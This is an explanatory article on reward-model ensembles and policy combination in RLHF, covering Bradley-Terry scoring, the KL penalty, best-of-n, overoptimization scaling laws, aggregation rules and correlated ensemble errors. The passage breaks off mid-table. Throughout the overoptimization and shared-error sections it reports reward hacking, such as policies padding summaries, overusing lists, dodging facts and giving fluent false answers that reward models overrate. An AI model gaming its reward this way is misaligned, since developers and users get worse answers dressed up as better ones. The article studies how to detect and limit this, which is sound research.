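# Combining reward models and policies in reinforcement learning from human feedback

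## How a reward model trains a policy, and why one may not be enough

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called a reward model or sometimes a preference model, learns from those comparisons to give any answer a single score. An optimization algorithm then adjusts the language model until its answers score higher. The language model being trained is called the policy, which in reinforcement learning means any rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Here, the actions are answers to a prompt. RLHF usually pairs one policy with one reward model. Combining models means using several reward models together or merging several trained policies into one. Researchers do this because a single reward model makes mistakes and because people want more than one thing from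 an answer.

### From preference pairs to scores

RLHF normally starts from a model already fine-tuned on written demonstrations. Developers sample two answers to the same prompt and ask an annotator which is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and warned that political positions change, and the annotator preferred that answer.

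A preference pair tells which answer won and leaves open by how much. To get from wins to scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every answer y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the chance of a person preferring y₂ to y₁ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y₂ preferred to y₁ | x) = σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

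Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this with Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

The reward model is usually a pretrained language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number. Training minimizes −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), averaged over the dataset, where y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. The loss shrinks as the preferred answer's score rises relative to the rejected answer's.

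### The objective and its KL penalty

The next step uses the scores to change the policy π. Its starting point, normally the fine-tuned model, also serves as the reference policy π_ref. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the standard objective as expected reward minus a penalty:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over answers drawn from the policy. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as the policy concentrates on answers that were improbable under the reference. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, and the coefficient β sets how much reward is subtracted per nat. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

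This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to one. The ideal policy is therefore the reference policy with its answers reweighted by their scores. This reweighting can greatly amplify scoring errors. At β = 0.1, an answer that the reward model overrates by one unit gains a factor of e^10, about 22,000, relative to an answer with a correct score.

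Computing Z(x) exactly is infeasible because it requires summing over all possible texts, so developers approximate the solution with reinforcement learning, most often using proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. Direct preference optimization, introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, rearranges the equation to express the reward in terms of the policy, then trains the policy on the preference pairs without a separate reward model.

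### Best-of-n

A reward model can also improve answers without any training of the policy. In best-of-n sampling, the developer draws n answers from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score. The distance that this moves the output distribution has a neat formula. Order all possible answers by score and give each a place u on a scale from 0 to 1. A single draw lands anywhere on the scale with equal density, while the best of n draws has density n·u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of that density over the winning answers gives

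KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

which comes to 0.64 nats for n = 4, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000. The cost in samples thus grows exponentially with the distance.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is only an upper bound, although many papers treat it as exact. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. Best-of-n can at most pick the good answer every time, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when every answer is so improbable that n draws will hardly ever contain a repeat. Long answers meet that condition more easily than one-word answers.

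### The free constant

Bradley-Terry training determines the differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt, but not their absolute level. Adding a constant C(x), which can differ for each prompt x, to the scores of all answers to that prompt changes neither the differences nor the loss. This is harmless with a single reward model. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the optimal policy stays the same, because the factor exp(C(x)/β) appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the solution and cancels. Best-of-n also chooses the same answer, because it only compares answers to the same prompt.

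When a developer combines two reward models, adding a constant to one model's scores can change which answer is chosen. Suppose the first model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1, while the second gives A −4 and B −2. A cautious developer who takes the lower of the two scores gets −4 for A and −2 for B, and picks B. Adding 10 to both of the second model's scores, which Bradley-Terry training permits, makes them 6 and 8. The lower scores are then 2 for A and 1 for B, so the developer picks A, though neither model has changed its ranking. The plain mean avoids this problem because the constant shifts both answers' averages equally.

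Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, conclude that the median and minimum of unadjusted scores are meaningless. They add a small penalty on (r(x, y_w) + r(x, y_l))² to the training loss, which fixes the constant by pulling the two scores of each pair toward a sum of zero. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) sets the mean reward for each prompt to zero before taking the minimum over an ensemble, a set of separate models whose scores a rule combines. Reward models trained on ratings of single answers, such as labels for factual accuracy, do not have this arbitrary constant.

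### Overoptimization

A reward model learns from a finite number of comparisons, and optimization then pushes the policy toward whatever the model scores highly, including outputs it scores highly by mistake. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to score apologies highly. Christiano and colleagues found an earlier example in the video game Pong. When they trained the reward predictor only on comparisons from the start of training, the resulting player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so volleys went on indefinitely.

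Such behaviour is called reward hacking. Overoptimization is the stage at which the reward model's score still rises while true quality falls. Detecting it requires a better judge than the reward model, which *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) calls "a stronger evaluation signal". A panel of people is the natural choice, but measuring a whole curve of true quality that way takes an enormous number of labels.

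In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as the winner. They then trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on these labels, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Finally, they optimized a policy against a proxy, using best-of-n or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

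The gold score rose at first and later fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fit the curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β·log d)

Here β is a fitted coefficient, unrelated to the penalty weight above. It governs the decline, and α governs the early rise. In the best-of-n formula, quality peaks at d = α/2β with a height of α²/4β, so halving β doubles both the distance to the peak and its height. Larger proxies had smaller β. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed that it predicted results at n = 60,000. They also found that PPO reaches the same gain at a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n, so a KL figure from one method does not apply to the other.

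In these experiments, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, and adding a KL penalty helped no more than stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. Overoptimization also occurs in methods that don't train a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits direct preference optimization and related methods, with GPT-4 win rates in place of gold scores.

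More data helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached. This peak grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. When M increases 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, √(log M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6. The evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for this exact formula. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted the results practically as well, while M and √M fitted them badly.

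The gold design counts mistakes shared by the proxy and the gold model as quality, which matters when combining models. Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not transfer to human judges. The experiment also doesn't measure the gap between what annotators mark and what people really want.

### Two reasons to combine

One motive for using several reward models is that each is a noisy estimate of the same thing. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, put typical agreement between human annotators at only 60 to 75%, so the labels themselves contain a good deal of error, and a different random seed in training adds more. Gao and colleagues work through the simplest case, in which the proxy score equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. Of any rise in the proxy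 score, only the fraction

Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(noise))

is real. If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is an illusion. Average five reward models with independent errors and the noise variance drops to a fifth, which lifts the real share from one half to five sixths.

This calculation overstates the benefit of averaging in two ways. In the simple noise model, the true reward never falls, however hard one optimizes, so this kind of noise cannot explain the decline seen in the experiments. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to answers unlike anything in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. Averaging corrects this only if the other reward models extrapolate differently, and models trained from the same pretrained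 network often do not.

The other limit is the amount of information in the comparisons. Aouad and colleagues prove, for an idealized setting with independent, normally distributed rewards, an upper bound on the gain that any method can achieve from M comparisons. In that setting, an ensemble trained on the same data could come closer to the bound but could not raise it.

Researchers have averaged reward models since the start of modern reinforcement learning from human feedback. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari players on human comparisons of short video clips, using an ensemble of three reward predictors. They trained each predictor on its own random resample of the comparisons, normalized the three outputs separately because the level of the rewards was arbitrary, and averaged them. They also used the ensemble to choose which pairs of clips to show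 people, picking those on which the predictors disagreed most. It is hard to tell how much the averaging contributed, because in the test without an ensemble they also picked pairs at random, and picking by disagreement made results worse on some tasks.

The second reason to combine reward models is to balance properties that can conflict. Eisenstein and colleagues found that policies tuned for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, while those tuned for general quality wrote summaries that were too wordy. Even two perfect reward models, one for each property, would push the policy in opposite directions. Averaging them gives a compromise rather than a better estimate of the truth, and someone has to choose the weights.

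The two motives are easy to confuse in practice, because annotators can disagree either through noise or because their preferences differ. Liu and colleagues describe human feedback as both noisy and heterogeneous across annotators. Suppose 60 of 100 people choose answer A over answer B. Bradley-Terry training turns this into a reward difference of about 0.4, whether all 100 were nearly undecided or 60 firmly preferred A and 40 just as firmly preferred B. Averaging removes noise in the first case but overrides a minority in the second.

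Developers can combine models at five places:

- the scores, where several reward models grade the same answer and a rule such as the mean or the minimum turns the grades into one reward;
- the weights of the reward models, where averaging the parameters of several networks gives one network to run;
- the objectives, where reward models for different properties enter a single training goal, each with its own importance;
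- the weights of the policies, where each policy trains on a different reward and the merging comes afterwards;
- the output probabilities, where the policies stay separate and their predictions mix as the text appears.

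## Combining the scores of reward models that share one objective

When several reward models learn the same objective, such as general helpfulness, a developer can have each of them score an answer and combine the scores into one number. That number replaces r(x, y) in the training objective, or ranks the answers in best-of-n. The rest of the training stays the same. The choice of rule for combining the scores matters most for answers on which the reward models disagree.

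### The rules

Let r₁, …, r_k be the scores that k reward models give to the same answer. Researchers mainly use five rules:

- mean: μ = (r₁ + … + r_k) / k
- median: the middle score when the scores stand in order of size
- minimum: the lowest of r₁, …, r_k
- mean minus standard deviation: μ − s
- mean minus variance: μ − λ·s²

Here s² is the variance, the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and s is its square root. The developer sets the coefficient λ. Coste and colleagues call the minimum "worst-case optimization" and the variance penalty "uncertainty-weighted optimization". The minimum and the two penalized means are conservative rules because they lower an answer's score when the reward models disagree about it.

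The mean, median and minimum tolerate different errors. If one of five models overrates an answer by 10 points, the mean rises by 2, and a policy can exploit that. The median of five scores stays within the range of the three accurate ones even if the other two are far too high or too low. The minimum tolerates four models that overrate an answer, but if a single model underrates a good answer, the combined score is too low.

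Coste and colleagues argue for taking the minimum score because the policy can then exploit an error only if every model in the ensemble makes it. A long search weakens this protection. Suppose each of five models badly overrates one bad answer in five, independently of the others. All five then overrate only one bad answer in 3,125, but a pool of 12,500 bad answers still contains about four of these, and best-of-n selects for them.

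If every reward model's scores double, the mean and the standard deviation double, but the variance quadruples. A value of λ that works for one set of reward models may therefore be too strong or too weak for another.

### An example with three reward models

Suppose three reward models score two answers to the same prompt. Answer A gets similar scores from all three: 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9. Answer B gets 5.0, 1.0 and 0.6, in the same order. The table shows how the rules combine these scores, with λ = 0.5 for the variance penalty, and includes a third answer, C.

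| Rule | A (2.0, 2.1, 1.9) | B (5.0, 1.0, 0.6) | C (4.0, 4.1, 3.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.00 | 2.20 | 4.00 |
| Median | 2.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| Minimum | 1.90 | 0.60 | 3.90 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 1.92 | 0.21 | 3.92 |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 2.00 | 0.23 | 4.00 |

The mean picks B over A because of one high score, while every other rule picks A. The variance penalty picks A for any λ above about 0.05, so this result does not depend on setting λ precisely.

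Now suppose C is a long, confident and false answer, and all three reward models have learned to score long, confident answers highly. C ranks first under every rule. Each model scores C two points higher than A, so the spread is the same for both answers, and no measure of disagreement can distinguish C from A.

The scores also don't show whether B is bad. The first model may have overrated it, or B may be an excellent answer of an unusual kind that only the first model scored correctly. A developer who chooses a conservative rule is assuming that high scores from a minority of models are usually mistakes.

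### Giving the scores a common zero

The example assumes that a score of 2 means the same thing in all three models. Ordinary Bradley-Terry training doesn't ensure this, because adding a constant to all of a model's scores doesn't change the training loss. Such a shift in one model's scores can reverse which response the minimum rule chooses, and the same is true of every other rule except the mean.

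Suppose the first model's scores had all come out 4 points lower. A would then have −2.0, 2.1 and 1.9, and B would have 1.0, 1.0 and 0.6. The variance penalty would now pick B, because the shift brings B's scores closer together and spreads A's apart. The median can also fail. If instead the second model's scores had come out 5 points higher and the third's 5 points lower, the first model would supply the middle score for both answers, and B would win by 5.0 to 2.0.

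The regularizer that Eisenstein and colleagues introduced removes the free constant during training. For each pair, the loss becomes

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) + η · (r(x, y_w) + r(x, y_l))²

with η = 0.01 in their experiments. The first term depends only on the difference between the two scores, and the second only on their sum. A model that scores a pair 7 and 5 pays a penalty of 0.01 × 12², or 1.44. It can avoid the penalty entirely by moving the scores to 1 and −1, which leaves the difference, and so the predicted preference, as it was. (The paper prints the term with a plus sign in an objective that training maximizes, where a penalty needs a minus sign. In a loss, the plus is correct.)

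After this training, a score of zero lies midway between the scores of two typical answers to a prompt. Reward models trained on the same pairs therefore share a zero point, at least on the prompts in the training data. On a new prompt, each model has to estimate where zero should be, and any remaining differences between these estimates still count as disagreement.

The coefficient has to be small because the penalty can distort the scores when a prompt has more than two answers. If the dataset compares three answers with one another, the three pairwise sums can all be zero only if every score is zero. The penalty then pulls the scores together, so they slightly understate how much better one answer is than another.

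### Five small reward models against a gold model

Coste and colleagues tested the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty using the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues. For the gold model, they used a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences, from AlpacaFarm, a set of tools and data for simulating human feedback. The policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of open language models. After fine-tuning on 10,000 demonstrations, the policy wrote two answers to each instruction, and the gold model marked the better one. The researchers also made a second version of these labelled pairs, in which they mislabelled 25% to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

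They then trained five reward models of 44 million parameters each on the full set of 46,000 prompts, changing only the random seed. The seed determined the starting values of the output layer and the order of the training examples. The finished models predicted between 60% and 75% of held-out preferences correctly.

The researchers optimized against each reward model separately and against all five together, using best-of-n up to n = 12,500 (a KL divergence of 8.4 nats) and PPO for 3,000 steps. Generating and scoring the best-of-n answers for 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours on an A100 graphics processor.

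With best-of-n and clean labels, all three rules ended about 30% above the average gold score of the single reward models. With noisy labels, the gain was as much as 75%. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimization in either setting, but the plain mean overoptimized when the labels were noisy.

The percentages are hard to interpret because a reward score has no natural zero, and moving the zero changes every percentage. Win rates are easier to interpret. At n = 12,500 with noisy labels, the ensemble chose an answer with a higher gold score than the single reward model's choice on 57.8% of prompts using the mean, 58.3% using the minimum and 58.2% using the variance penalty. The margins of error are about one point, so the three rules are indistinguishable on this measure, and most of the benefit came from using five reward models instead of one rather than from the choice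 of rule.

The rule for combining scores mattered more with PPO. For the 44-million-parameter models without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty (β = 0.01) prevented it without noticeably reducing quality. A single reward model needed β = 0.2, and the policy then improved considerably less. The mean gave its best result on noisy labels at β = 0.1.

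In PPO with noisy labels, the variance penalty had a higher win rate than the mean for both smaller and larger reward models. With members of 7 million parameters, the mean won 50.8% of comparisons against single models, the minimum 57.9%, and the variance penalty 59.0%. With members of 1.3 billion parameters, about the size of the policy, the mean won 56.2% and the variance penalty 63.1%. These figures have margins of error of three to four percentage points.

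Coste and colleagues also recorded how much the five reward models disagreed during PPO, which helps explain the difference. With noisy labels, the variance among their scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean, but only by about 20% when it trained with a variance penalty of λ = 0.1. Training on the mean thus moved the policy toward answers that some reward models scored much higher than others did.

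The experiment gives a reason to doubt that a developer can avoid the expense of an ensemble by training five reward models and keeping the best. The five models differed only slightly in their loss on held-out preference pairs, and the loss did not predict which of them would lead to overoptimization. Some of them did, but the one with the highest loss did not.

Other results suggest that the method needs little tuning. Adding a fourth member to the ensemble improved results noticeably, adding a fifth made little difference, and a wide range of λ worked. The gains remained when the researchers mislabelled 35% of the pairs, and when they extended PPO to 10,000 steps with a KL penalty of 0.01. Larger reward models and more data also raised quality, and using an ensemble added to those gains.

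However, the artificial noise is easier to overcome than real disagreement. When a random quarter of the pairs are mislabelled, the better answer still wins most comparisons, so a reward model with enough data would recover the correct ranking. Human annotators can err in a consistent direction, for example by favouring longer answers, and more data of that kind reinforces the error. The five models also shared every wrong label, so the ensemble could average away only the part of each model's error that depended on its seed.

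Sample answers from the experiment show the same limit. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, a policy trained with PPO on a single reward model kept repeating that the airport was a major hub. The policies trained with conservative rules wrote more sensible text, but the one trained on the minimum said the airport was about 43 miles away, and the one trained with the variance penalty said about 70. Best-of-n answers put the same airport 10.7 and 23.7 miles away. Like answer C in the example, a fluent answer with a false distance can get a high score from every reward model in the ensemble.

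### How cautious to be

The mean, the minimum and the variance penalty can be seen as different degrees of caution. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from an imaginary opponent who may shift weight among the reward models to make an answer look bad. The opponent pays a cost of τ for every nat by which the weights move away from equal shares. The answer's score is the lowest total of weighted reward and cost that the opponent can reach:

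R = −τ · log[(e^(−r₁/τ) + … + e^(−r_k/τ)) / k]

If τ is very large, the opponent is penalized too heavily to change the weights, and R equals the mean. As τ approaches zero, the opponent puts all the weight on the lowest score, and R approaches the minimum. At τ = 1, answer B from the example scores 1.18, with 59% of the weight on the lowest score, 40% on the middle one and less than 1% on the 5.0. Answer A keeps a score of 2.00, because its scores are nearly equal and shifting weight among them barely changes the average.

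If the possible rewards for an answer follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance s², the formula reduces exactly to μ − s²/(2τ), which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2τ). For other distributions, the variance penalty only approximates the formula, and the approximation can be poor. With τ = 1, and so λ = 0.5, the penalty gives B a score of 0.23, although no weighted average of 5.0, 1.0 and 0.6 can be less than 0.6. The first model's high score raises the variance so much that B ends up with a lower score than any model gave it.

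Hahami and colleagues propose setting τ equal to the KL coefficient β by default, which would spare the developer from tuning λ. This default looks doubtful given the numbers from the earlier experiment. At β = 0.01 it gives λ = 50, a hundred times the 0.5 that Coste and colleagues used for their main results, and answer B would score about −195. Hahami and colleagues note that the two coefficients serve different purposes and need not be equal. Their paper is purely theoretical, so the default has no experimental support yet.

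A small ensemble also estimates variance poorly. For scores that follow a bell curve, the typical relative error of a variance estimated from k models is √(2/(k − 1)), which is 71% for five models and 100% for three. Even so, measuring the variance across an ensemble is the predominant way to estimate the uncertainty of reward models, according to *RewardUQ* (2026). An alternative is to train one reward model to predict both a mean and a variance for each answer. The predicted variance estimates how noisy the labels are, rather than how little the model knows about an unfamiliar answer.

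Hahami and colleagues show that treating the reward as unknown and averaging over its possible values in the standard Bayesian way raises an uncertain answer's score, to μ + s²/(2β) if the reward is normally distributed. The ideal policy weights answers by e^(r/β), which rises ever more steeply with r, so the chance that an answer is excellent adds more weight than the chance that it is poor takes away. Uncertainty alone is therefore no reason to penalize an answer. The reason for a penalty is that policy training and best-of-n search select for high scores, and an unusually high score is more likely than a typical one to contain an error in the answer's favour.

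Coste and colleagues acknowledge that the minimum's conservatism has a drawback. If the scores are normally distributed around the true reward with standard deviation σ, the lowest of five is on average 1.16σ below the true reward. When σ is the same for every answer, this lowers all average scores equally and doesn't change their ranking. But reward models' scores tend to vary more for answers unlike their training data. For example, if an ordinary answer has a true reward of 2.0 and σ = 0.3, and an unusual one has a true reward of 2.5 and σ = 0.9, the minimum averages 1.65 for the ordinary answer and 1.45 for the unusual one, even though the unusual one is better.

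The variance penalty avoids this mistake at λ = 0.5 but makes it at λ = 1. The loss from penalizing disagreement therefore depends on the size of λ and on how often unusual answers are good. The loss will be small if the policy mostly drifts toward nonsense. It can be larger if the policy is meant to find better answers than those in its training data, because the reward models are least reliable on the best answers it finds.

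The minimum is also a noisier estimate than the mean or the median. If five reward models have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, the standard deviation of the combined score is 0.45σ for the mean, 0.54σ for the median and 0.67σ for the minimum. If the errors are independent and equally large for all answers, the mean is the best of the three, and a conservative rule discards information. The minimum is worth using only when errors are much larger for some answers than for others.

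### Larger models and repeated training

Coste and colleagues left open whether their results would hold with other data or larger language models, and when developers retrain the reward models on fresh labels as the policy changes. Few tests of the rules on larger models have been published so far, and none of those discussed here settles which rule is best.

The advantage of conservative rules looks weaker on other data. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference labels and found only small differences between the rules, with the mean usually best or close to it. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* compared six ways of scoring, including the minimum and an uncertainty penalty, and none chose better answers than the plain mean. That comparison used only grade-school mathematics problems and a small language model that solved 3% of them.

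The test with the largest models is indirect. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared their own reward model, InfoRM, with existing methods by training four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. InfoRM compresses each answer into a representation that keeps only what predicts human preference. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers from the resulting policies in both orders. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that InfoRM won on prompts asking for helpful answers, so a lower figure means a stronger competing method.

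| Opponent of InfoRM | Llama2-7B | Llama3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 58.5 | 40.5 | 75.5 | 71.1 |
| Mean | 49.2 | 37.3 | 40.3 | 34.8 |
| Minimum | 44.0 | 36.1 | 55.5 | 46.2 |
| Variance penalty | 48.7 | 37.5 | 49.7 | 44.9 |

Every ensemble was a stronger opponent than the single reward model, though the differences were slight on Llama3-8B. The minimum did best on the two Llama models and the mean did best on Mistral and Qwen, as they did on the other three sets of test prompts. The variance penalty never came first. Miao and colleagues did not compare the ensembles with each other directly, so small gaps between them are weak evidence that one is better. The 15-point gap between the mean and the minimum on Mistral is stronger evidence, and it goes against the pattern in the smaller experiments with noisy labels.

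The same tests indicate that an ensemble does not replace the KL penalty. On prompts that test for harmless answers, across all four language models, InfoRM won 25 to 38% of comparisons against a single reward model with a KL penalty and 46 to 57% against the ensembles, which apparently ran without a penalty. On the helpfulness prompts the ensembles did better than the single model, and the penalty seems to have limited how much the policy improved. Miao and colleagues report that reward hacking was more common on the harmlessness prompts, which would explain why the penalty helped there.

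Retraining the reward models can also reduce overoptimization, because fresh labels cover the kinds of answers that the policy has started to write. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) used a gold model to simulate repeated rounds of training. Overoptimization decreased with each round as the reward models came closer to the gold model, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds, and overoptimization never disappeared completely. In later rounds, an ensemble would still have some errors to guard against, though probably fewer.

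## Why an ensemble keeps the errors its members share

When every reward model in an ensemble overrates the same answer, no rule for combining their scores can correct the mistake. Answer C in the example above, which was long, confident and false, came first under all five rules. An ensemble's value therefore depends on how often its members make the same mistakes. The members usually start from the same pretrained network and learn from the same set of comparisons, differing only in the random seed or the sample of comparisons each one sees.

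### Members built on one pretrained network

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, found an early sign that such members are too alike. They wanted to use disagreement within an ensemble for active learning, in which people judge only the comparisons from which a reward model will learn most. This should reduce the number of labels needed, and disagreement is one way to guess which comparisons to label.

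Gleave and Irving fine-tuned several copies of a 417-million-parameter language model to judge summaries of Reddit posts. They chose each training comparison by drawing 16 at random and keeping the one on which the copies disagreed most. Each copy had its own randomly initialized output layer and trained on its own random half of the chosen comparisons. After 4,096 labels, the ensemble was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen comparisons.

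Perhaps all the comparisons were about equally informative, in which case no method of choosing among them could have helped. To measure the link between disagreement and error, Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on the full dataset and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained ensembles on part of the data, with labels drawn from those predictions. The rank correlation between an ensemble's disagreement and its error was at most 0.36, where 1 would mean that more disagreement always came with more error. With a correlation that low, the members sometimes agree closely on a wrong prediction.

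They suspected that the ensemble members were alike because they all came from one pretrained model. If so, using few labels conflicts with making the members differ. Fine-tuning needs few labels because the result stays close to the pretrained network, and that closeness also keeps the members similar.

To test this suspicion, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained T5, a language model from Google, five times from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five runs differed only in the random seed, which set the starting parameters and the sample of web text the model read. They then fine-tuned each pretrained network five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each size and task. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant, and summarizing news articles without factual errors.

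On held-out data like their training data, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points depending on task and model size. They disagreed more on answers selected by optimization. When one reward model picked the best of n answers, models built from the same pretrained network rated that answer higher than models built from a different one, and this gap remained at larger model sizes. For Reddit summaries and assistant replies, two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different answers from the same 16 more than half the time. After the policy was trained with PPO, the reward models agreed less on how to rank its summaries, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

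The five members of an ensemble could differ in their pretraining seeds or only in their fine-tuning seeds. Eisenstein and colleagues compared both kinds of ensemble with single reward models, using the largest reward models for best-of-n selection of Reddit summaries. A still larger T5 reward model judged whether the chosen summary beat one from the policy before optimization. Summaries chosen by ensembles that differed in pretraining won 90% of these comparisons, compared with 87.3% for ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning and an average of 85.3% for single reward models. Varying only the fine-tuning therefore reduced losses by about a seventh relative to single models, and varying the pretraining reduced them by about a third.

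The T5 judge was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it may have shared some of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with PaLM 2, a general language model that had not been trained on those data. PaLM 2 also rated ensembles above single models, and on Reddit summaries it rated ensembles with varied pretraining above those with varied fine-tuning. On assistant replies, the difference between the two types of ensemble was not significant with best-of-n. PaLM 2 detected more reward hacking than the T5 judge in the policies trained with PPO, which supports the worry that a judge trained on the same preferences misses some reward hacking.

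### Errors that every member made

Varied pretraining did not eliminate reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues compared the trained policies' outputs with the preference data by hand and found five behaviors that the ensembles did not prevent. The measurements below come from ensembles whose members had varied pretraining and whose scores were combined with a plain mean.

When trained as an assistant, the policy learned to write more lists, although the preference data gave no sign that people wanted them. About 8% of the replies in the data were formatted as lists, with no difference between preferred and rejected replies. After PPO, the share was roughly 50%, both for the policy trained with the ensemble and for the policies trained with three of its five members individually.

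On Reddit posts, the ensemble's policy doubled the length of its summaries. Annotators had slightly favoured longer summaries, but even the ones they preferred were much shorter than the policy's. The longest sequence of characters that a summary shared with the original post, in the same order, also doubled. This was partly because the summaries were longer, though annotators had also slightly favoured copying. In the news task, the reward models scored only whether the article supported the summary, so the policies produced shorter summaries that left out numbers, since a vague summary contains fewer claims to get wrong. Ensembles gave only small gains on this task, and varying the pretraining made little difference.

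Ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimization moves the policy away from that boundary, into regions where the members can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Suppose that annotators slightly favour longer summaries, and three reward models learn to add 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 points for each extra sentence. Ten extra sentences then earn 9, 10 and 11 points, so the members disagree more, but even the lowest score has risen. If the combined score were the mean minus half the variance, it would keep rising up to 150 extra sentences.

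Coste and colleagues had judged ensembles more favourably, because conservative rules for combining the members' scores removed overoptimization from their best-of-n experiments. The errors they added to their simulated labels were random, so they didn't give every member the same bias, as annotators' preference for longer answers can. The gold model also supplied both the labels and the final scores, so those scores could not reveal a bias that the reward models had learned from it.

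The two studies also trained their policies differently. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy almost to convergence for each strength of the KL penalty, while Coste and colleagues followed a policy's progress during training. A policy partway through training may not yet have exploited all the errors it could. Neither study asked people to judge the final answers, so it is unknown how much lists and long summaries helped or annoyed readers.

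### Counting the independent members

The loss from shared errors has a simple formula if a single number can describe how strongly the errors move together. Let e₁, …, e_J be the errors of J reward models on an answer, each the difference between the score and the true quality. Assume that every error has variance σ², and let ρ be the average correlation between the errors of two members. The variance of a sum is the sum of all variances and covariances. Here that means J variances of σ² and J(J − 1) covariances that average ρσ². Dividing by J² gives the variance of the error in the plain mean:

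Var(ē) = [J·σ² + J(J − 1)·ρσ²] / J² = σ² · [1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J]

As J grows, the first term in the brackets disappears and the other approaches ρ. Independent errors would give σ²/J, so the ensemble is only as good as a smaller number of independent members:

J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from Leslie Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling. For five members (J = 5) whose errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.6, it gives 5/3.4, or 1.47 effective members. The variance of the error falls by 32%, compared with 80% for five independent members. In the earlier example, where true reward and noise had equal variance, five independent reward models raised the share of any score increase that came from true reward from 50% to about 83%. At ρ = 0.6, they raise it only to about 60%.

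The table shows the effective number of members for other sizes and correlations.

| Average correlation ρ | 2 members | 5 members | 20 members | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 5.00 | 20.00 | none |
| 0.3 | 1.54 | 2.27 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
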